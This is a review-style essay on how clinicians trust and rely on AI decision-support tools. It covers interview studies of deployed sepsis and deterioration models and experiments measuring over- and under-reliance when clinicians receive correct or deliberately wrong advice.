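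In *Health Care Professionals’ Experience of Using AI*, Ayorinde, Mensah and colleagues (2024) reviewed only studies of machine-learning tools in routine use. They screened 7,552 titles and found 25 such studies, from nine countries. Some users believed the tool improved their decisions, some said it only confirmed what they already thought, and others found it useless. Many still worried about not understanding the output. Experience with these tools therefore does not lead clinicians to one opinion, and much seems to depend on the particular tool and how the hospital introduced it. *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* describes interviews in cancer care. Most participants had played no part in designing the tools their institutions acquired, and several said the tools did not fully meet their needs.

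### How much users need to understand

Two interview studies of deployed systems seem to disagree about whether clinicians need to understand a model before they trust it.

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital in the northeastern United States between October 2018 and April 2019. All of them had used TREWS, a machine-learning system for detecting sepsis, for at least six months. None fully understood how it worked. Some believed it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had. It actually used patterns learned from past records to combine the patient's history and current condition into a risk score. The clinicians used it anyway, and did not think knowing the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions.

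Clinicians trusted TREWS partly because they had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patient. Many had started using it because a colleague or department head recommended it. Some had seen how the developers tested it, and one emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled the ones in that department. The deployment team also came to staff meetings, answered questions and adjusted the alerts in response to comments. The poor quality of the previous alert helped too. One physician recalled that the old alert kept prompting for another lactate test even after the physician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

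Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant at two Mass General Brigham hospitals, all of whom had used a tool called CONCERN for one to six months. CONCERN uses the way nurses document care, including the wording of their notes and how often they record vital signs, to predict which patients will deteriorate. It marks each patient green, yellow or red. The clinicians wanted to understand both how the tool worked in general and what had changed a particular patient's colour. When asked how they would decide whether it was accurate, some said they would need to understand it better.

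The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they use "understanding" in different senses. Schwartz and colleagues defined it as feeling able to form a mental model of a system and predict what it will do. The TREWS users had gained much of this understanding by watching the system for months, and they could do without an explanation of the calculation.

The tools also differed in how easily a clinician could check a warning. At the request of staff, TREWS waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before it alerted, so the physician could examine the patient and find something wrong. CONCERN could turn yellow because a nurse had been writing more than usual, and one physician remembered a patient whose extra paperwork had nothing to do with deterioration. If there is nothing to find at the bedside, the clinician has to judge the model itself, and an explanation becomes more important.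 Limited training was probably another reason, since the pandemic left few chances to teach people about CONCERN in person. The CONCERN interviewer also asked directly about understanding, because it was part of the study's theory, while Henry and colleagues drew their themes from the transcripts.

Delaying alerts until clinicians can verify them seems likely to earn trust, but it gives up some of the early warning that is the main reason for having a model. Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade users to act before symptoms appeared. The answers were evidence from clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis. A hospital could get some of the same effect as that experience, without waiting for another missed case, by showing staff past cases that the model correctly flagged and their colleagues missed. Several physicians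 at Duke had asked for this kind of feedback.

### Trusting a model because it agrees

The CONCERN users judged accuracy mainly by comparing the tool's colour with their own impression of the patient. Agreement increased their trust and disagreement reduced it, although some treated the score as one piece of information among many and did not mind an occasional mismatch. None of them asked for a figure on how often the tool was right until the interviewer raised it. By contrast, clinicians in an earlier study of simulated tools, cited by Schwartz and colleagues, said they wanted a certainty score with each prediction.

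How often a physician agrees with a model is a weak guide to the model's accuracy. Suppose a physician is right about 80% of patients, each judgement has only two possible answers, and the model's errors are unrelated to the physician's. They will agree in 68% of cases if the model is also right 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and in 56% if it is right only 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). Over 20 patients, that is roughly 14 agreements against 11, a difference few people would notice during a busy week. An AI specialist who compares thousands of predictions with outcomes could easily tell the two models apart.

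This way of judging a model works worst when the model and the clinician disagree. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview research, found that clinicians considered explanations crucial particularly when the output differed from their own judgement. A hospital with limited money for explanations could therefore spend it on those cases, provided the software records the clinician's initial judgement.

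### Questions about the variables

Clinicians can ask probing questions about a model without knowing the mathematics behind it. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia, for *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*. The clinicians used Q-ADDS, a much simpler tool than TREWS or CONCERN. It turns one set of vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more, and nurses must take set steps at higher scores, up to calling the emergency team. Even so, nurses complained that nobody at the hospital seemed to know how it produced its scores, which suggests that a simple algorithm does not help users much unless someone explains it to them.

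They asked about variables the tool left out, variables it included, and values that were wrong. The last column of the table lists ways an AI specialist could respond.

| Question | Example from Brisbane | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing? | Low blood oxygen is normal for some people with chronic lung disease, but the score ignores diagnoses, drugs and earlier readings | Add these variables and test whether predictions improve |
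| How much does each variable count? | Doctors wanted to see the size and direction of each effect | Show how the score moves as one value changes |
| Is this value real? | A single unusually high breathing rate caused an unnecessary alert | Count the false alerts that a second reading would prevent, and the delay to true ones |

One junior doctor described night-time calls about a patient with no symptoms whose systolic blood pressure had dropped from its usual 95 to 89, just below the alert threshold of 90. The doctor wanted to change the criteria for such patients and have the score recalculated. Three other doctors warned against altering the criteria for emergency calls just because a score was high and unchanging, since these patients were still at risk. Past records could help settle the argument by showing how many unnecessary calls a new threshold would have prevented and how many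 deteriorating patients it would have missed.

### What developers and clinicians mean by an explanation

Developers can answer a clinician's question correctly without giving the clinician what they wanted. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) followed 112 developers and clinicians who were designing explanations for a decision support system together. The research team included intensive-care specialists at University Hospital Zurich. The developers wanted to make the model interpretable, while the clinicians wanted to know whether its output was clinically plausible. The groups also differed in what they treated as the source of truth, which for the developers was the data. An emergency physician in the TREWS study described the limits of relying on data, saying that the system "can't help you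 with what it can't see".

An explanation can meet either goal without meeting the other.

| | It reflects what the model did | It does not reflect what the model did |
|---|---|---|
| It makes medical sense | Some reassurance | False reassurance |
| It makes no medical sense | A flaw in the model, or a real pattern that clinicians had not noticed | A misleading reason to distrust a sound model |

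The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk belongs in the bottom left cell. Its rule accurately described what the model had learned, which is why it was alarming. If the developers had revised the explanations until doctors found them plausible, the error would have been harder to find.

This suggests that AI specialists should first confirm that an explanation matches the model's behaviour, which clinicians cannot do by looking at a screen. Clinicians can then judge whether the pattern the explanation shows makes sense and suggest what might have caused it, though an unfamiliar pattern may still be correct.

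The TREWS screen gave correct explanations that could mislead. It starred the measurements that mattered most to the score, which the developers chose by replacing each value with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changed. A star beside a lactate result means that the score would have been quite different with an average lactate, not that lactate made the patient ill or that lowering it would help. Many CONCERN users wanted to know which single value had turned a patient's score yellow, but in many such models no single value does. The busy TREWS users had little time to explore the stars, so someone has to explain what such a display means before the shift starts.

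### Nurses, physicians and less experienced staff

Nurses and prescribers gave Schwartz and colleagues largely similar answers, but only nurses worried about whether they were documenting "correctly" for the score. Some had changed what they wrote, or said they would, to make CONCERN reflect their own view of the patient. Its developers had trained it on notes that nurses wrote for other purposes, so entries meant to influence the score could make its predictions less reliable. AI specialists might see the resulting drift without knowing its cause.

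One nurse also said a red score would be evidence that a patient needed intervention. But the score is based largely on nurses' own records, so it is not an independent second opinion, as with Duke's sepsis model.

Elsewhere, doctors and nurses wanted information that suited their own tasks. Doctors in Brisbane preferred the probability of a specific event, while nurses were more interested in what they had to do in response to a given score. At Penn, nurses valued an alert they could use to press for action, and prescribers wanted the patient's previous antibiotics and culture results. This is good evidence for giving each profession its own display, but weaker evidence that nurses and doctors think differently about AI. The nurses in Brisbane were generally more experienced than the doctors, so experience could explain some of the difference.

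Clinicians at Penn and in Brisbane thought prediction tools were most useful to beginners. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025) reports the same opinion, based on only two of the 50 studies it reviews. CONCERN users said they might depend on the tool more at night, when they cover more patients and know them less well.

Beginners may also be the least able to notice when a tool is wrong. Experienced nurses in Brisbane reported that junior staff had suspected a patient was getting worse but failed to act because the score had not reached the threshold. This is a serious form of over-reliance, because the staff treated the absence of an alert as permission to wait. Since these are senior staff's accounts of their juniors, observation or an experiment would be needed to show how often this happens.

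### Autonomy and the fear of losing skills

For *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (2026), Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues interviewed seven physicians at two German hospitals in the summer of 2024. All had first-hand experience with a tool that helps choose antibiotics for patients with sepsis. Most did not expect AI to reduce their clinical autonomy, and all thought that physicians should remain the decision-makers. Some feared that if AI could cut costs, hospital managers or insurers would push physicians into following it.

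Some TREWS users similarly worried that regulators might use such systems to standardise care even when the clinician disagreed. In Brisbane, clinicians complained about mandatory responses to a score. In all three places, much of the threat to autonomy came from the rules an institution might attach to the output. A hospital can address that directly by letting clinicians override the advice without penalty and recording their reasons.

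The fear of *deskilling*, the loss of unaided ability after regular use of automated help, is harder to answer. It came up among the German physicians, the TREWS users and the UK clinicians who discussed electrocardiograms. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, an intensive-care physician said their own examination skills were worse than their predecessors' and that younger colleagues' skills had eroded further. The decline this physician described may have other causes, such as easier access to scans and laboratory tests.

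The interviews show that clinicians worry about deskilling, but none of these studies tested anyone's unaided skill before and after using AI. The interviews also suggest that having trainees assess the patient before they see the score would be a sensible precaution. Blythe and colleagues recommend something similar for a different reason. Their participants had seen people fixate on sepsis because a warning had mentioned it, and overlook a more obvious problem.

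### How far stated trust can be believed

The people in these studies volunteered, and many were young. The CONCERN users were 31 years old on average, and everyone at Penn had less than 10 years of hospital experience. Henry and colleagues recruited only people who had used TREWS for six months, which excluded anyone who had given up sooner. Henry had also helped develop the system. Schwartz and colleagues invited people who had not taken up CONCERN, but the participants knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team and may have softened their criticism.

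Small samples are reasonable for discovering what kinds of reasons people give. Schwartz and colleagues heard nothing new after the 11th interview. But small samples can easily miss rarer views. If one clinician in ten holds an opinion, the chance that nobody in a random sample of *n* people holds it is 0.9ⁿ, or about 17% for 17 people and 48% for seven. Volunteers are not a random sample, so the real chance could be higher or lower, and "most physicians" in a study of seven can't be taken as an estimate for the profession.

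Most of the systems were also prediction models. Only one of Tun's 27 studies tested a large language model, and in it five clinicians rated ChatGPT's suggestions for improving alerts. People's reasons for trusting a tool that produces fluent written arguments may be quite different from the reasons they give for trusting one that displays a coloured circle.

Finally, clinicians may not know what influences them. Physicians told Henry and colleagues that a TREWS alert might make them think of another diagnosis, but they said this was different from being swayed by it. Schwartz and colleagues saw no tendency to over-rely on CONCERN, but their evidence was the clinicians' own descriptions of what they did. Someone who accepted a wrong prediction without noticing the error cannot report it in an interview. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to show clinicians advice whose accuracy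 is known and record what they decide.

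## Experiments on accuracy: clinicians given right and wrong advice

The simplest experiments compare clinicians' decisions with and without a model's advice. Many also test the model alone, which shows whether the clinician adds anything. In some experiments, researchers deliberately make part of the advice wrong and measure how often clinicians follow the wrong advice.

### Physicians with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

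Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, the language model that then powered the paid version of ChatGPT. The trial ran in November and December 2023. Both groups could also use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The cases were adapted from real patients and had never been publicly released, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

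For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored these answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial makes a large average benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about 82 seconds less on each case, which took roughly nine minutes, but this difference could be due to chance.

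The researchers then ran GPT-4 alone on the same cases, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 points higher (2 to 30) than the physicians without GPT-4. The physicians who had GPT-4 therefore had access to better answers than their own but gained little from them.

One possible reason, which the trial did not test, is that the physicians did not know how to prompt ChatGPT well. The researchers had revised their own prompt several times, while 14 of the 50 physicians had used ChatGPT at most once. Physicians who used it more than once a month gained 5 points from access, but the interval was −7 to 16, so this is weak evidence that practice helps. Another untested possibility is that physicians saw the right diagnosis and dismissed it because it contradicted their first impression.

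GPT-4's lead is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. It rests on 18 answers to six cases. The scoring gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model can do in seconds and a physician under time pressure may cut short. Someone had also already examined each patient, ordered the first tests and written up the results, so GPT-4 did not have to do a large part of diagnosis.

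### Radiologists who gave a model too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied how professional radiologists combine an AI's predictions with their own judgment. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw the predictions and whether they saw contextual information, meaning facts about the patient that the AI did not have. Contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues kept the conclusion about predictions in their August 2026 revision.

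They attribute this to the radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of their own reading.

Suppose 10% of patients have a collapsed lung, and a radiologist suspects one six times as often in patients who have it as in patients who don't. The radiologist's suspicion raises the odds from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. A model that is just as accurate then flags the same scan. If its errors were unrelated to the radiologist's, its flag would multiply the odds by six again, to 36:9, or 80%. But both have examined the same image, and both could mistake a fold of skin for a collapsed lung. If they always made the same errors, the model's flag would add nothing and the probability would still be 40%. The true probability is somewhere between 40% and 80%, so a radiologist who assumes the errors are unrelated will be too confident.

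The radiologist may also discount the model, counting its opinion as a factor of two instead of six. When the two agree, the odds become 12:9, or 57%, so the discount partly cancels the overconfidence. When they disagree, the two equally accurate opinions should offset each other and return the probability to 10%, but the radiologist who discounts the model will put it at 25%. Underweighting therefore does the most damage in cases where a second opinion could have changed the decision.

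Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be better to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI help. That follows from their results, but a hospital would need to know beforehand which cases suit the AI. It would also have to accept decisions that no clinician had checked, which is hard to reconcile with rules that require human oversight.

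### Why two are rarely better than the better one

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or crowd workers, and many of the tasks were not medical.

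The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The arithmetic of disagreement explains how both can happen. Suppose a physician and a model each judge 100 yes-or-no cases.

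| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 69 | 6 |
| Physician wrong | 18 | 7 |

The physician alone gets 75 cases right, and the model alone gets 87. If the physician decides first, then sees the model's answer and changes only some of the decisions on which they disagree, the final number of correct decisions is:

Physician's correct decisions + (relative AI reliance × 18) − [(1 − relative self-reliance) × 6]

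A physician who switches to the model's answer in half of all disagreements, without being able to tell which answer is right, corrects 9 decisions and changes 3 from right to wrong. That leaves 81 correct decisions, more than the physician makes alone but fewer than the model does. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average.

To be more accurate than the model, the physician has to reject more wrong suggestions than right ones. Here, the model's suggestion is wrong in only 6 of the disagreements and right in 18, so a physician who rejected all 6 wrong suggestions could reject at most 5 of the right ones and still be more accurate than the model. This gets harder if the model improves and the physician doesn't, because there are fewer errors to catch and usually more right suggestions to reject by mistake.

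The pooled effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task alone. When AI was better, adding a person lowered performance compared with AI alone (*g* = −0.54), but when people were better, the combination outperformed both people alone and AI alone (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI.

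| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the advice is wrong. This fits the figures, since people who switched at random could not have reached 90% on the birds. However, the pooled experiments did not test the explanation directly.

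If the law or good sense requires a clinician to make the decision, the comparison that matters to patients is between the clinician with the model and the clinician without it, even if the model alone would do better than both. Most experiments also remove the clinician's main advantage, since everyone works from the same written case or image and no one can examine the patient. Agarwal and colleagues restored some of that advantage to radiologists and found that it helped.

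Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular tool will perform. Choosing between fixed options showed a loss compared with the better performer (*g* = −0.27), while creating something, such as a text or image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance (*g* = 0.19). Writing a list of possible diagnoses resembles both kinds of task. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend. Those three had a positive average result (*g* = 0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether that approach works.

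Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that in the typical study, participants came for a single session, had no practice and made 30 decisions without finding out whether they were right. Only 10 of the papers had a condition in which participants learned the correct answers. Measured against whichever was stronger alone, the person or the AI, the two together did somewhat better with this feedback (*g* = 0.12) than without it (*g* = −0.17), although neither figure clearly differs from zero.

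The criticism is fair, but the evidence is tentative because no study randomised feedback, and the studies that offered it may have differed from the others in other ways. It is also unclear how much feedback hospitals can provide. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a scan showed cancer, and clinicians may never find out whether a patient who got early antibiotics had sepsis.

### Later trials of language models

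Trials of physicians using language models since Goh's have had somewhat more favourable results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks where information arrived in stages. It also cites work suggesting larger benefits if physicians are first trained in AI, or if the software has them work through the diagnosis with the model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) reports a trial of 60 licensed physicians that examined the effect of access to a language model after such training.

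The 2026 study tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while the physician was still questioning a simulated patient. This is closer to a real consultation than a finished vignette is, because the physician can act on a suggestion by asking another question. However, the system's suggestions can also steer the physician towards the wrong diagnosis earlier, and the study reported a sign of over-reliance.

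Goh's trial no longer represents all the evidence on open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it the only randomised trial on the subject, but Sánchez excluded preprints, chose the studies alone and did not aim for completeness. Many of the newer studies also have weaknesses. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases unaided and then diagnosed the same 40 with a language model later that day, so some of any improvement could come from seeing the cases a second time.

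It now seems likely that a good language model can help physicians who know how to use it. But a trial that compares only physicians with and without access to the model can't show whether physicians usually improve on the model's own answer.

### When the suggestion is wrong

An average can hide serious harm in the cases where the model errs. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), one of the studies Sánchez appraises, shows this most clearly. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that the suggested grades came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

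| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. A department that looked only at cases with correct suggestions would see little difference between beginners and experts, and wouldn't learn how much beginners depended on the software until it made a mistake.

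The table shows the radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, but not with no suggestion. Right suggestions presumably made some radiologists more accurate than they would have been unaided, so wrong suggestions probably lowered beginners' accuracy by less than the 60-point gap in the table.

AI can also mislead clinicians when it fails to mark a finding. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, in which 10 breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But the result fits what the experienced nurses in Brisbane said about junior colleagues who waited because a score had not reached its threshold.

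Language models can mislead physicians in the same way, even those trained to use them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a trial for physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

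| | Recommendations without planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These are averages over all six cases. If the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, the reasoning score on the three with flawed advice fell by about 28 points. Participants could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read the bad advice was therefore probably larger.

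The result suggests that hospitals cannot count on a training course to prevent over-reliance, but it does not show that training is useless. Every participant had taken the course, so untrained physicians might have done even worse. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, have since tested prompts that encourage physicians to check the AI's advice.

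Prediction models have also misled clinicians. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a deliberately biased imaging model reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

### Outcomes that contradicted the AI

Clinicians who follow bad advice might still correct themselves once they see what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

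The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for everyone, and in the second it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each type of patient, from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
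| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both types | 50 | 0 |

The false label did the most harm in the first experiment. Physicians withheld the drug from 44% of the "less sensitive" patients, although it would have raised each patient's chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. That works out to six or seven lost recoveries per 30 patients with that label, compared with one or two per 30 "highly sensitive" patients.

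The physicians' choices made the mistake hard to see. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 19 of those 30 recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30. Anyone who only counted recoveries would have thought the AI was right. To find the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group. The same thing can happen on a ward if staff treat flagged patients more intensively and then credit the model when those patients do well.

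Vinas and colleagues' conclusion that the physicians failed to learn from evidence seems a little harsh for the first experiment. An average participant treated about 27 patients of one type and 17 of the other. With groups that small, chance could easily make the recovery rates differ by 20 percentage points or more in either direction, so a physician who started out believing the label would not have seen enough patients to rule out a real difference. The instructions also gave no information about whether anyone had validated the AI, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been reasonable for a disease that no participant had heard of.

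The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. An average participant saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate, which is enough evidence to reject a large effect. Yet the physicians rated the drug at 67.6 for one type and 47.2 for the other. The higher rating is close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps many physicians noticed how often treated patients recovered but did not consider how often untreated patients did.

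The word "AI" probably did not cause any of this. An earlier version of the experiment found the same pattern among members of the public, using a classification that was not described as AI-based. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians received identical advice attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, according to Sánchez. Clinicians may therefore over-rely on a model mostly because people tend to accept advice when they are unsure. If so, warning clinicians about AI in particular may not help them much.

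In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as reliable, or who were more positive about AI in general, did not follow the label significantly more than other physicians did.

### How over-reliance and under-reliance occur together

The radiologists in Agarwal's study gave AI advice too little weight, while those in Dratsch's gave it far too much. Both findings can be true, even of the same person. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the physician who switched in half of all disagreements ignored 9 right suggestions and accepted 3 wrong ones. Telling that physician to trust the model more would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second, and telling them to be more sceptical would do the reverse. To reduce both, the physician would need to get better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

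That ability depends partly on the task. A clinician can check a spot that software marks on an image by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helps more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea by varying how easy the same advice is to check. Even with an image to look at, clinicians can accept wrong advice. In Dratsch's study, the radiologists could see the whole mammogram, but many followed wrong advice about a grade that requires judgement.

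Experience has less consistent effects. In mammography, it partly protected clinicians against wrong suggestions. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 made no clear difference for fully qualified physicians (an estimated gain of 0.5 points) or for those still in training (3 points). The orthopaedic study found no statistically significant difference in benefit by seniority (P = 0.10), but it was too small to rule one out. Participants in the two experiments by Vinas and colleagues averaged 13 and 11 years of professional experience, and still followed a useless label. The disease was invented, so their experience gave them nothing to compare the label with. Experience probably protects clinicians mainly when they know the particular problem well enough to form their own opinion.

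A run of good or bad advice can also affect how much people rely on a model. Dratsch's radiologists saw 10 correct suggestions before the first error. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite other experiments in which early mistakes made people sceptical of later advice. Two colleagues using the same model could come to rely on it quite differently because one happened to see its errors in the first week.

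It may also matter whether clinicians make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians saw the AI's label before deciding anything, as they would with most deployed tools. A clinician who sees the answer first may look mainly for findings that support it. *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022) reports interviews with physicians who had just tried a decision support system. Some had used its recommendation as a starting point, but a large proportion preferred to finish their own assessment first and then use the system to question it.

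Their preference makes sense as a defence against over-reliance, and asking physicians to answer first also records what they thought before seeing the advice. But people can become attached to an answer once they have given it. If Goh's physicians did dismiss correct suggestions because they had already settled on a diagnosis, asking everyone to commit first could increase under-reliance. Goh's and Qazi's trials do not resolve this, because their physicians could consult the model whenever they liked. A hospital might reasonably choose the order according to which error is worse, for example by asking for the clinician's view first where a wrong suggestion could lead to a dangerous treatment.

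### How far the results apply to practice

The planted errors were far more common than errors in most tools that radiologists use. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases and in half of the vignettes for one of Qazi's groups. If the mammography suggestions had been wrong 5% of the time, and the radiologists had reacted to each error in the same way, overall accuracy would have been about 77% instead of 62% for inexperienced readers and about 80% instead of 71% for very experienced readers. The lower error rate would reduce the average harm but not the risk to each patient with a wrong suggestion.

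However, radiologists might react differently. Frequent errors give people a reason to be suspicious, so a tool that is nearly always right could make them check less and miss a larger share of its errors. The experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger, because they did not vary the error rate.

The objection about error rates also does not hold for every kind of tool. In many of the hospitals that have measured them, about four in five sepsis alerts are false, a higher proportion than in any of these trials. Clinicians soon learn that most of these alerts are wrong, and the main problem may be that they stop paying attention to the true ones. We can learn little about this problem from results with a credible tool that makes occasional errors.

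In several experiments, the researchers also simulated the AI or altered the advice. This helps measure how people respond to error, because the researchers know exactly what was wrong. But deliberate errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. A physician can check a laboratory result that a model invented against the chart, but has no such check when a model overlooks a rare disease. The language models tested, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024), are also ageing. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be subtler, so these trials can't predict how many of them a physician would catch.

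No patient was at risk in any of these trials. A physician who knew that someone could die might check more carefully, and could return to the bedside to ask another question. But the same physician might also have 12 other patients waiting, unlike a participant in a quiet room with nine minutes for each case. *Do as AI say* was also limited by its use of only eight cases, a web-based tool and a sample that leaned towards less experienced physicians. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues were the most artificial, because the physicians knew nothing about a patient except the AI's label. These physicians were also recruited online, and nobody independently verified that they were doctors.

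Evidence from real care, though mixed, suggests that wrong advice also misleads clinicians outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to patients receiving unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Dratsch's radiologists had a much higher error rate, perhaps because an electrocardiogram is easier to check than the images they read.

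*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) offers more reassuring evidence from a randomised trial with real patients. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's assessments from the notes of those who did not. Wholesale copying should have made the notes differ, so it is unlikely to have happened. The result doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed a serious error, or whether they paid much attention to the chatbot at all.

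Most experiments also end within hours, while clinicians may use a tool for years. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they use it. They separate the effect of having the tool into two parts:

Total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change in accuracy when clinicians first use a model, and the habituation effect is the further change after repeated use. Suppose physicians diagnose 74% of cases correctly without a model and 80% on the first day with it. A year later, they check its answers less carefully and get 76% right. The immediate effect is +6 points, the habituation effect is −4, and the lasting benefit is +2. The gain measured in a one-day trial would be three times the lasting benefit. If the physicians had instead learned which suggestions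 to distrust, the same trial would have underestimated the lasting benefit.

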